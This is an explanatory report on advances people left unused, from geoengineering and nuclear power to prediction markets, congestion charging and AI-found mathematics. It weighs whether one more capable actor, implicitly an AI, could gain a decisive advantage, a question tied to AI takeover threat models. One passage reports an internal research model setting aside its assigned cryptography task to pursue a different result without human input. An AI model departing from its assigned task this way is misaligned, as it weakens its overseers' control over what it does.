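People also reject some advances deliberately. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The project looks for promising examples, so its cases can show that such restraint happens, but not how often.

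Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. The most discussed method would spread reflective particles through the stratosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The estimated benefit far exceeds the cost, but no single actor would receive close to all of it. A large country might gain a net $10 billion or so a year, at most a hundredth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building dykes. The largest oil companies could perhaps afford the programme, but they would gain little and might lose access to important markets.

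Opponents mostly stopped the technology long before anyone could use it. Until 2006 researchers avoided the subject, publishing one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Running experiments proved harder, because most climate scientists were against the idea, which discouraged government funders, and environmental groups organised against particular tests. Rick Korzekwa notes in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the three studies, that critics oppose experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, which would itself require experiments.

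Korzekwa is not surprised that countries have yet to use geoengineering, since it would work within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. He thinks the lack of research does need explaining. The estimated benefit is also less certain than it seems. AI Impacts judges the risks to be much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of geoengineering. These regional effects matter because a government that expected to lose its monsoon would give little weight to the average effect worldwide.

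The taboo has weakened since AI Impacts published its study, though opposition has become more organised. Researchers at Harvard abandoned a planned stratospheric experiment in 2024 after Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden, as Poulin recounts in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", has released sulphur dioxide from balloons, most recently in February 2026. In 2025 it disclosed a total of only about a tenth of a ton to the US government. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published the primer, reports that many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

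Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £57 million in 2025 and is funding five outdoor experiments. The only one that concerns the stratosphere will expose milligrams of mineral dust at high altitude and bring all of it back. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists that experiment for 2026 to 2028. Private plans are more ambitious. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particles, has raised $75 million and wants to sell to governments, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

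More than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains deeply divided over money, governance and use. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) notes that six decades of papers have not settled whether sunlight reflection is usable at all, and proposes 45 research activities that might.

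Sources disagree about whether one actor could carry out solar geoengineering alone. Researchers at the London School of Economics describe a "free-driver effect", in which the method is so cheap that one country, or even one billionaire, could pay to cool the whole planet. They add that other countries might respond with measures to warm it again. Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, think that even non-state groups could do it and that governments might struggle to stop them. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate.

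Greater skill would improve the engineering and the forecasts only up to a point. Lazard's collection attributes part of the uncertainty about regional effects to natural chaotic variation, which better models cannot remove. Even with a perfect forecast, governments would still argue over what the temperature should be.

### Blame for harm, none for delay

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then expose them to the disease. An ordinary trial has to wait until enough of its thousands of participants catch the disease. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and can finish in two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials.

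AI Impacts estimates that these trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic in the United States had been two months shorter, the country would have avoided $0.8–1.8 trillion in losses and 90,000–110,000 deaths. Comparing deaths before and after vaccines became widely available gives a lower estimate of 20,000 deaths avoided. AI Impacts considers both estimates likely to be too low.

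The two-month figure depends on the generous assumption that all the preparation could have been complete by July 2020. Researchers must first grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which typically takes at least 12 to 18 months and might take eight at best. Even on the fastest schedule, they would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started in March 2020, they would have been ready in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. The approach would therefore have saved time mainly if the world had prepared in advance. AI Impacts also considers exposing volunteers directly to infected people, which might have saved six months, but calls that estimate very speculative.

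Other estimates vary just as widely. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites research estimating that the trials would have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. Both ranges span a factor of eight, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how much time the trials would have saved.

The people who decide whether such trials go ahead have good reason to be cautious. In the United States, review boards judge whether medical research is ethical. Suppose a board considers a trial with a 95 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of killing ten volunteers. Approval would save about 950 lives on average. But if the trial succeeds, the scientists get the credit, while if the volunteers die, newspapers will name the board along with the dead. If the board refuses, 1,000 people may die of the disease without anybody knowing that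 the trial would have saved them.

AI Impacts calls this asymmetric justice, and adds that American boards need not justify their decisions and that researchers cannot appeal them. But Congress created the system in 1974 in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board that weighed only the expected number of lives saved might approve some of the abuses the system was meant to prevent.

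Challenge trials remain legal but unusual. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, for 25 pathogens. In 2024 the vaccine funder CEPI and the European Union backed a project led by Imperial College London to develop such trials for inhaled and nasal coronavirus vaccines. In 2025 and 2026 researchers still used the method only for selected diseases, and most new vaccines depended on large conventional trials.

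A more capable company could have designed a better vaccine, but it would still have faced the delay because it could not have approved its own trial. A state can change its own rules, and Russia and China both relaxed theirs to approve vaccines before Western countries did. Those vaccines were less effective, which AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes to the concentration of the best medical research in the West. An actor with both the power to relax the rules and the skill to develop an effective vaccine would have done better than either side, provided that people trusted a vaccine developed so quickly.

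### Lack of use keeps costs high

The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles, because makers learn from each unit they build. If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, a unit costs about 11 per cent as much as the first one after ten doublings. If production stops after three doublings, the cost stays at 51 per cent. The technology then looks too expensive to be worth building, although it might have become cheap if production had continued.

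Nuclear power seems to be an example. According to Korzekwa, reactors were getting cheaper at a normal rate until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and slowed the learning that lowered costs. AI Impacts found that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. South Korea, by contrast, builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost.

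AI Impacts puts the American loss at tens of billions of dollars a year. Its calculation moves 20 per cent of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear power at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour:

0.2 × 4 billion MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year, and lower emissions would avoid some $30 billion in climate damage. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that nuclear power replaces coal. Coal supplied only 20 per cent of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation amounts to replacing all of it. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and it would prevent only about 2,000 early deaths a year.

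The cost of Germany's decision is easier to estimate because the country closed working nuclear plants. AI Impacts cites research which found that shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion.

AI Impacts is unsure why American regulators became so strict. The regulators may have had no incentive to see plants built, or anti-nuclear campaigners may have pushed up costs on purpose. Not everyone agrees that the rules are excessive. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends nuclear safety standards against efforts to loosen them to get more electricity for AI companies.

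A skilled designer could replace some of the lost experience with better calculation, but someone still has to build the early, expensive plants. Competitors can then learn from those plants without paying for them. France got past this stage because its government ordered a series of reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate. Better engineering would not have helped in Italy, where 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan for new reactors in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident.

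### Who could profit alone

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three case studies is whether anyone was seriously tempted. The gains to society are enormous, but much of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't sell. Vaccine makers may also have had less to gain than it seemed. AI Impacts' study of challenge trials suggests that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing two months earlier, but Korzekwa points out that demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. If the private gain was small, the cases are as much evidence that companies could capture little of the value as they are evidence of strong norms.

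For premise 2, the obstacles matter most where they affect one actor less than its rivals. Greater skill removes a gap in knowledge, but it does not by itself change laws or other people's incentives. An actor might still get round a law through persuasion, bribery or force, but these require abilities other than invention. In the table, "profit" means a gain to the actor itself after its costs.

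| Cause | Example | Could one actor profit alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The people who decide do not benefit | Bank of Japan before 2013 | No, because only the bank could change its policy |
| The developer captures too little | New uses for unpatented drugs | Rarely for a company, unless it can develop them very cheaply; a government can count the public's gain as its own |
| Knowledge sits in separate groups | The maser | Yes, if it can combine the knowledge and build the device |
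| Everyone must move together | Sweden's change to driving on the right | No, unless it can order or pay enough others to move |
| Norms discourage research and use | Geoengineering | Perhaps a large country, if others did not retaliate |
| Regulators fear blame for harm | Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Perhaps a vaccine maker, but only with a regulator's approval |
| Lack of use keeps costs high | Nuclear power in the United States | Perhaps a state that can pay for a long series of plants; a company would bear the early costs while rivals learned from it |

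## Better institutions that few people use

Many unrealised advances are social. They are ways of organising work, making decisions or sharing out scarce things that people have tried successfully but that remain rare. A company can adopt some of these on its own, such as a better way to run a factory or forecast sales. Others, such as a charge for driving into a city centre or a new voting system, need the consent of a whole society, or at least of its government.

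An actor that wants to get ahead benefits directly only from methods it can adopt alone, since these need nobody else's permission and most of the gain stays inside the organisation. A company that wanted a congestion charge would first have to persuade voters, and the charge would speed up its competitors' lorries too. States are a partial exception. A country can gain on others by improving its own institutions, but its government has to win over or overrule the citizens who would lose.

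### Management in Indian weaving mills

The best evidence on methods that a firm can adopt alone comes from cotton mills near Mumbai. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms, which averaged about 270 employees and 20 years in business. The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines before they break down. At the start, 93 per cent of the plants chosen for help recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent checked the records daily and none had a standard way of acting on them.

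All the plants in the experiment received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The treatment plants then received four more months of help carrying out the recommendations. They increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for the control plants. The recommendations evidently had much less effect without someone on the factory floor to help carry them out.

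Productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs combined, rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The treated plants scrapped less cloth, had fewer loom breakdowns and held less stock. Profits rose by an estimated $325,000 a year per plant. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in nine or ten months.

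That is a large gain to leave unclaimed for 20 years. The owners seem mainly to have lacked information. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, which calls this evidence speculative, reports that owners doubted the common practices would raise profits and had often never heard of the rarer ones. Competition had not driven the badly run mills out of business, apparently because managers at better-run firms lacked the time to expand and take their customers.

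The researchers went back in 2017. A leading consultancy's rule of thumb was that such improvements last about three years, so by then all of them should have gone. In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues report that the treatment plants used 25 per cent of the practices before the experiment, 60 per cent at the end of it and 46 per cent in 2017. The control plants used 28, 40 and 32 per cent. From the number of looms per employee, the researchers inferred that output per worker was about 35 per cent higher in the treated firms than in the others. With only 17 firms, chance could have changed any of these figures a good deal. But they resemble results from post-war Italy, where firms that sent managers to the United States for training under the Marshall Plan were 15 per cent more productive after one year and 31 per cent after ten.

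Every treated plant used fewer of the practices in 2017 than in 2011, and the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices they dropped. The practices spread to other plants owned by the same firms, until the plants that had received no help were as well run as those that had. But they hardly spread between the firms in the study. Bloom and colleagues found no control firm that said it had learned from a treated one, even though nobody had patented the methods or tried to hide them. This matters for premise 3 because it suggests that a better-organised actor might keep its advantage for years without secrecy.

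### Prediction markets inside companies

Many large companies have tried a cheaper improvement and then given it up. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. To somebody who thinks the event has probability *p*, the contract is worth

*p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $*p*.

If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 54 cents, anyone who thinks the event more than 54 per cent likely expects to gain by buying, and anyone who thinks it less likely expects to gain by selling. The price can therefore serve as the group's estimate of the probability. Companies that run such markets hope that an engineer who would never tell the boss a deadline is hopeless will bet against it. At Siemens in the 1990s, an internal market predicted that a software project would be late while the ordinary planning tools still suggested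 it could finish on time.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest such markets, at Google, Ford and a basic materials company they call Firm X. They named it as Koch Industries in their 2013 draft. Google let all its employees trade and offered $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Koch invited 58 people, of whom 57 took part, and paid them nothing.

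At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error about a quarter lower than those of the company's expert, which makes the typical error about 13 per cent smaller (the square root of 0.75 is 0.87). The comparison covered six models over 13 weeks, too few for the result to be statistically significant. Google's market beat its benchmark by a similar margin and Koch's by 8 or 9 per cent, but at both companies the benchmark was a set of ranges that a knowledgeable colleague had drawn up for the market, perhaps with less care than went into Ford's official forecast.

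Not every prediction market did well. In another Ford market, on whether focus groups would like new features, traders badly overrated those with only mixed support among employees. In Google's markets, staff were too optimistic about finishing their own projects on time, although that bias faded as traders gained experience.

The forecasts sometimes changed decisions. Google had failed to fill a senior executive position for six consecutive quarters, and traders in the prediction market thought it unlikely to succeed in the next. In response, an executive changed the plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Ford decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner partly because of its employees' forecasts.

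In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) list more than 25 large companies that have used prediction markets and find that most did so only briefly. They advised the lending company that commissioned the report not to start a prediction market, though they said they were much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than about why.

One possible reason is that managers dislike what the markets reveal. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure. An executive whose project is struggling may not want anyone to measure its prospects. Managers may also have more respectable concerns. Staff who learn that a project will probably fail may stop working hard on it. In a listed company, they may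 also then hold inside information, which is why Google kept the goals that mattered most to its share price out of its market.

The economist Robin Hanson, who built one of the first company markets in 1990, argues in Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* that as long as few firms use these markets, a manager who proposes one looks bad, because the proposal implies that people on the project are not telling the truth through the usual channels. If most firms used them, a manager who refused one would seem to have something to hide. Sweden faced the same kind of trap over which side of the road to drive on, but here a chief executive could end it within one company by ordering a market for every project.

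Google's experience suggests more ordinary causes. Dan Schwarz, who built the company's second prediction market, recounts in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that the first was popular, but its founders' real aim was to launch it to the public. American gambling law prevented this, the team gradually left, and the market closed in 2011. Schwarz started a new one in 2020, which attracted about 15,000 employees. He then offered better forecasts to the managers who decided how much data-centre capacity to buy, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most accepted that his forecasts would be more accurate, but they had other priorities, such as being able to explain a forecast, adjust it and hold somebody responsible for it.

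Yagudin and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that if these markets were extremely useful, one company could hardly have kept that secret, because employees change jobs. Very profitable practices failed to spread among the weaving mills for decades, which weakens this argument. But thousands of people have used Google's markets and moved on to other technology companies, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why few companies use them. The markets probably improve forecasts, but by too little for most managers to notice or to think worth the trouble.

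Prediction markets also conflict with secrecy, which an actor trying to keep a lead would need. When Schwarz showed a market to a vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, the vice-president replied that it would help divisions share information, which was contrary to the division's aims.

### Cheap forecasts from AI

Since 2025 a company has also been able to get good forecasts from AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people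 with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.

AI forecasting systems are also cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7 per cent. A second system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

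Such systems remove several of the obstacles that Yagudin and colleagues describe, because nobody has to recruit traders or take up employees' time. But they can't draw on what an engineer knows and hasn't written down, and they don't make executives more willing to hear that a project is failing. Several companies sell them, so a rival can buy much the same forecasts for the same few dollars, and the advantage would go to whoever acted on them.

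Public betting on prediction markets has meanwhile grown to tens of billions of dollars a month, as Parisi (2026) reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. Employers now worry mainly that their staff will use inside information to bet on these sites. Prediction markets have evidently become popular as entertainment but remain rare in the offices where their inventors expected them to be most useful.

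### Charging for roads

A driver who joins a crowded road slows everyone behind. If one more car delays each of 300 others by two seconds, they lose ten minutes in all, but its driver has no reason to take that into account. In the 1950s William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University in New York, proposed charging drivers for that delay, with higher charges at busier times. In 1959 he presented a scheme for Washington to a committee of the US Congress that included electronic equipment to identify each car.

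Singapore introduced the first large congestion-charging scheme in 1975. Drivers bought a paper licence and displayed it on the windscreen, and wardens checked for it at the edge of the central zone. Traffic entering the zone in the morning rush fell by more than 40 per cent, further than the government had intended. Singapore didn't switch to electronic charging until 1998. Paper licences and wardens were enough to run the scheme, so a lack of technology can't explain why other cities waited.

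Politics better explains why few cities charge drivers for congestion. Drivers know exactly what a charge will cost them but have to imagine the quicker journey. Stockholm dealt with this by holding a seven-month trial in 2006, in which drivers paid to cross a boundary around the centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Only about a third of residents had favoured the charge shortly before the trial, but about 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep it in the referendum that followed. Support kept growing after the charge became permanent in 2007. Most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes opposed it. The national government went ahead anyway and promised the revenue for new roads, which gave drivers outside the city something in return.

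New York took much longer. Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed a congestion charge in 2007, but the State Assembly dropped it the following year without a vote. The state finally approved one in 2019, largely to pay for public transport. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, then brought it back at $9 instead of $15. It began in January 2025. The federal government tried to cancel it within weeks, but a federal judge blocked the attempt. In the first year, about 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone, and the charge raised more than $500 million.

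New York, Vickrey's own city, adopted his idea some 65 years after he worked out how to do it and half a century after Singapore showed that it worked. Further evidence does not seem to have been decisive. Even if a more capable economist had designed a better charge for the city in 1975, it would still have failed in the Assembly.

### Why kidney exchange spread

Some designed institutions do catch on. Many people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but whose blood or tissue type does not match. Two such patients can solve the problem by swapping donors. Felix Rapaport, a transplant surgeon, suggested this in 1986, South Korean surgeons carried out early exchanges in 1991, and American hospitals followed in 2000.

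A hospital that knows only a few pairs will rarely find two that fit. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding the best set of swaps in a large pool, and worked with surgeons in New England to set up a programme. A later improvement was the chain, in which someone donates a kidney to a stranger, whose relative then gives one to a second patient, and so on. The operations in a two-way swap normally take place at the same time, because no contract can force a donor to go through with it. In a chain each patient receives a kidney before their own relative gives one, so if somebody backs out, no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. American hospitals now carry out more than 1,000 exchange transplants a year.

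Kidney exchange lies between the two kinds of reform. One hospital with two incompatible donor-patient pairs can start it alone, as a mill can start maintaining its looms, but it works far better when many hospitals join. Everyone who takes part gains and hardly anyone loses, but it still needed legislation. The United States had banned payment for organs in 1984, and lawyers worried that a swap might count as payment until Congress said in 2007 that it did not. German law in effect ruled out exchanges for decades by restricting living donation to people with close personal ties.

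Even this success is incomplete. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2019 that hospitals arranged most American kidney exchanges themselves instead of sending their patient-donor pairs to national pools, where more patients would have found a match. They estimated that fixing this could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. A hospital bears the cost of taking part in a national pool, but much of the benefit goes to other hospitals' patients.

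### From a trial to a whole system

A successful trial may be a poor guide to what happens when a government adopts the method everywhere. In Kenya, extra teachers on short-term contracts raised pupils' test scores in schools where a charity ran the scheme. Tessa Bold and colleagues found no gain where the government ran the same scheme, which the teachers' union was fighting at the time. The charity's staff were part of the reason the scheme had worked. Management consulting has a similar problem, as lighter programmes in firms smaller than the Mumbai mills mostly faded within three years.

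A new or tightly run organisation can avoid some of this, because it has fewer people with something to lose and can choose who joins. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota reopened a closed GM car plant in California, staffed mostly by its former workers, and Toyota's methods soon made it one of GM's best. GM then spent years trying to introduce the same methods in its older plants. The Mumbai owners could also copy practices from one of their plants to another without asking anyone.

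The reply has limits. Google was young, rich and full of people who liked prediction markets, yet its first one closed after six years. The mills lost practices whenever a manager left. An organisation staffed by AI systems might retain practices better, since it could copy a good manager to every plant and never lose the original. But this is a conjecture, and the organisation would still not control its customers, suppliers or regulators.

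### The size of the advantage

The measured gains from better organisation are large for a business but small compared with what the argument for decisive advantage needs. Productivity in a well-run economy grows by perhaps 2 per cent a year, so the 17 per cent gain in the Indian mills equals about eight years of ordinary growth, and the 35 per cent difference in output per worker after eight years equals about fifteen years of it. The treated mills moved ahead and stayed ahead, but they did not keep improving faster than the rest.

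They also started far behind. The consultants taught them what factories in rich countries already did, and a leading company or army has much less left to learn from others. Comparisons across many firms give a similar order of magnitude. Bloom (2019) finds that management practices account for more than 20 per cent of the variation in productivity between American plants, which is about as much as research spending accounts for, or more. Bloom and Lemos attribute about a quarter of the productivity gaps within and between countries to management. If one country is four times as productive as another and management accounts for a quarter of the gap in proportional terms, matching the richer country's management would raise the poorer country's productivity by about 41 per cent, since the fourth root of 4 is 1.41.

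Paul Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. That would take 59 separate gains of 17 per cent, multiplied together. Nobody has found close to 59 independent improvements in management, and the known ones overlap.

Between evenly matched rivals, a gain of tens of per cent could still decide who wins a market, and reorganising an army may have decided some wars. Better organisation could matter most in research, where the benefit accumulates. If two laboratories started level and one was organised well enough to make discoveries 17 per cent faster, it would be 1.7 years ahead after ten years, provided its rival learned nothing from it. The 17 per cent figure comes from the weaving mills and is only a guess for research, since no experiment has measured whether better organisation speeds up discovery by that much.

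## Advances that need only reasoning and computing

Better management probably speeds up discovery by tens of per cent, if at all. Much larger gains are possible for advances that need only reasoning and computing, such as proofs, algorithms and software fixes, because nobody has to build a factory, recruit patients or win a vote. AI systems produced so many of these advances in 2026 that they offer the best test yet of how much was within reach.

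### Why cheap checking matters

Research mostly alternates between proposing an idea and finding out whether it works. If success takes *m* attempts, and each attempt needs a time *t* for thinking and a time *c* for checking, then

total time = *m* × (*t* + *c*).

Suppose a project takes 100 attempts to succeed, and each attempt requires a day of thought and then a check. If each check also takes a day, the project lasts 200 days, and someone who thinks 1,000 times faster still needs just over 100 days. If each check takes one second, the project lasts about 100 days, and the faster thinker finishes in about two and a half hours.

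Quick automated checks also make up for poor judgement. A system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 would be dangerous for designing bridges, but it can be very good at finding proofs if a computer rejects the 999 failures overnight.

Factoring is an extreme case of a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone can confirm an answer with a single division. Proofs written in a proof assistant such as Lean are now almost as easy to check, because a program confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, but that is far less work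 than reading a long proof.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Medicine has no such program. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool for such searches, sets out the steps:

1. Searching the literature on Raynaud's, Swanson found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
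2. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. Fish oil might therefore relieve Raynaud's.

The argument combined 34 articles on blood and Raynaud's with 25 on fish oil and blood. Nobody had published the conclusion, although anyone with access to a medical library could have reached it.

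Testing the idea required patients. Doctors at Albany Medical College in New York State gave 32 people either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive oil placebo. When they reported that fish oil seemed to delay attacks in the cold, Swanson took this as support for his method. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), found the benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. It bases the idea on how these oils affect blood vessels, so the doctors may have reached it without Swanson. One small trial is weak evidence, and the usual first drug for the condition is still nifedipine, a blood-pressure medicine.

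The first reported repeat of Swanson's search came ten years later, in 1996, when Gordon and Lindsay found the same link, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. But such a search also turns up many other candidates. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined measure put it 1,512th. A doctor who tested the first list in order, with 32 patients per trial, would need 32,800 patients to reach fish oil. The comparison is a little unfair to Swanson, who by this account already had fish oil in mind rather than starting from the disease alone. It does show that when candidates are expensive to test, much of the skill lies in choosing which ones to test.

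### Solutions that were already in print

Mathematicians can check a rediscovered solution by reading it. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left problems in more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them, which had 1,105 entries in October 2025, 685 of them marked open. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional had searched online for a published solution and not found one. They searched again using GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, and it found published solutions to ten of the problems and notable partial progress on ten others.

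AI systems have since contributed new solutions as well, but it is difficult to tell which of their solutions are new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts from a public record of AI work on Erdős problems. For 57 problems, an AI system produced a result without significant human help and nobody has found comparable published work. For another 24, somebody later found comparable work. So about three in ten of the results that had looked new resembled something already published, and people may yet find earlier work matching others.

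Google DeepMind tried its Aletheia system on 700 problems listed as open and settled 13, some by finding existing solutions. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 in 700 as a success rate, because nobody had established how many of the 700 were really open.

People had tried to solve the unit distance problem, though findings like these led some to think that Erdős's problems had survived only because nobody had tried them. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he came to believe that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Thomas Bloom put the problem on a top-ten list in April 2026. An AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture a month later, far sooner than Bloom had expected.

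According to Bloom's *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a solver had to try seriously to disprove something that Erdős had often said was true. The solver also had to know class field theory, a branch of number theory, well enough to see that existing results would answer the central question. Many people had worked on the problem, but they had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and few of them knew class field theory. The maser had a similar history.

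### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and researchers have looked for the lowest possible exponent since then. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2.

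*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the best known exponent for matrix multiplication by 2024 as about 2.371. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. On 24 November it published another, showing that no method can do better. The second proof is by contradiction and uses networks of simple operations that test whether all the words in a list are different. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, these networks could be shrunk repeatedly until they were smaller than a separately proved minimum.

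A large improvement needed a new idea. Specialists had never stopped working on the problem, but François Le Gall, one of them, described the gains since 1987 as "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" in Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024). More work of the same kind would probably have brought more small gains. Yet the proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable builds on a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, so a mathematician might have found it decades ago. Once the proof existed, others could follow it quickly. Before the end of October, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written it up with an explicit algorithm (*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, 2026).

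The November proof is 111 pages long and depends on companion papers, so refereeing it would once have taken months. Within eleven days of its release, an outside group had rebuilt the Lean version on its own machines and run it through two separate checking programs, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

### Two hypotheses about hard problems

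The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of the *n* points in a network, and its textbook method, from 1962, takes about *n*³ steps. After decades in which nobody lowered either exponent, computer scientists hypothesised that nobody could. They used these hypotheses to argue that dozens of other problems must be hard too.

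*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude found the underlying algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, which rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a single session of 16 million tokens (roughly 12 million words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the algorithm and strengthened the results.

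Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a question about matrices. A tall, narrow matrix with *N* rows and *D* columns is multiplied by a short, wide one with *D* rows and *N* columns. The product has *N*² entries, but only one in every √*D* of them is wanted.

- Computing the wanted entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps.
- Computing the whole product, by a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, takes slightly more than *N*².
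- The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries, and takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063.

This works when *D* is much smaller than *N*.

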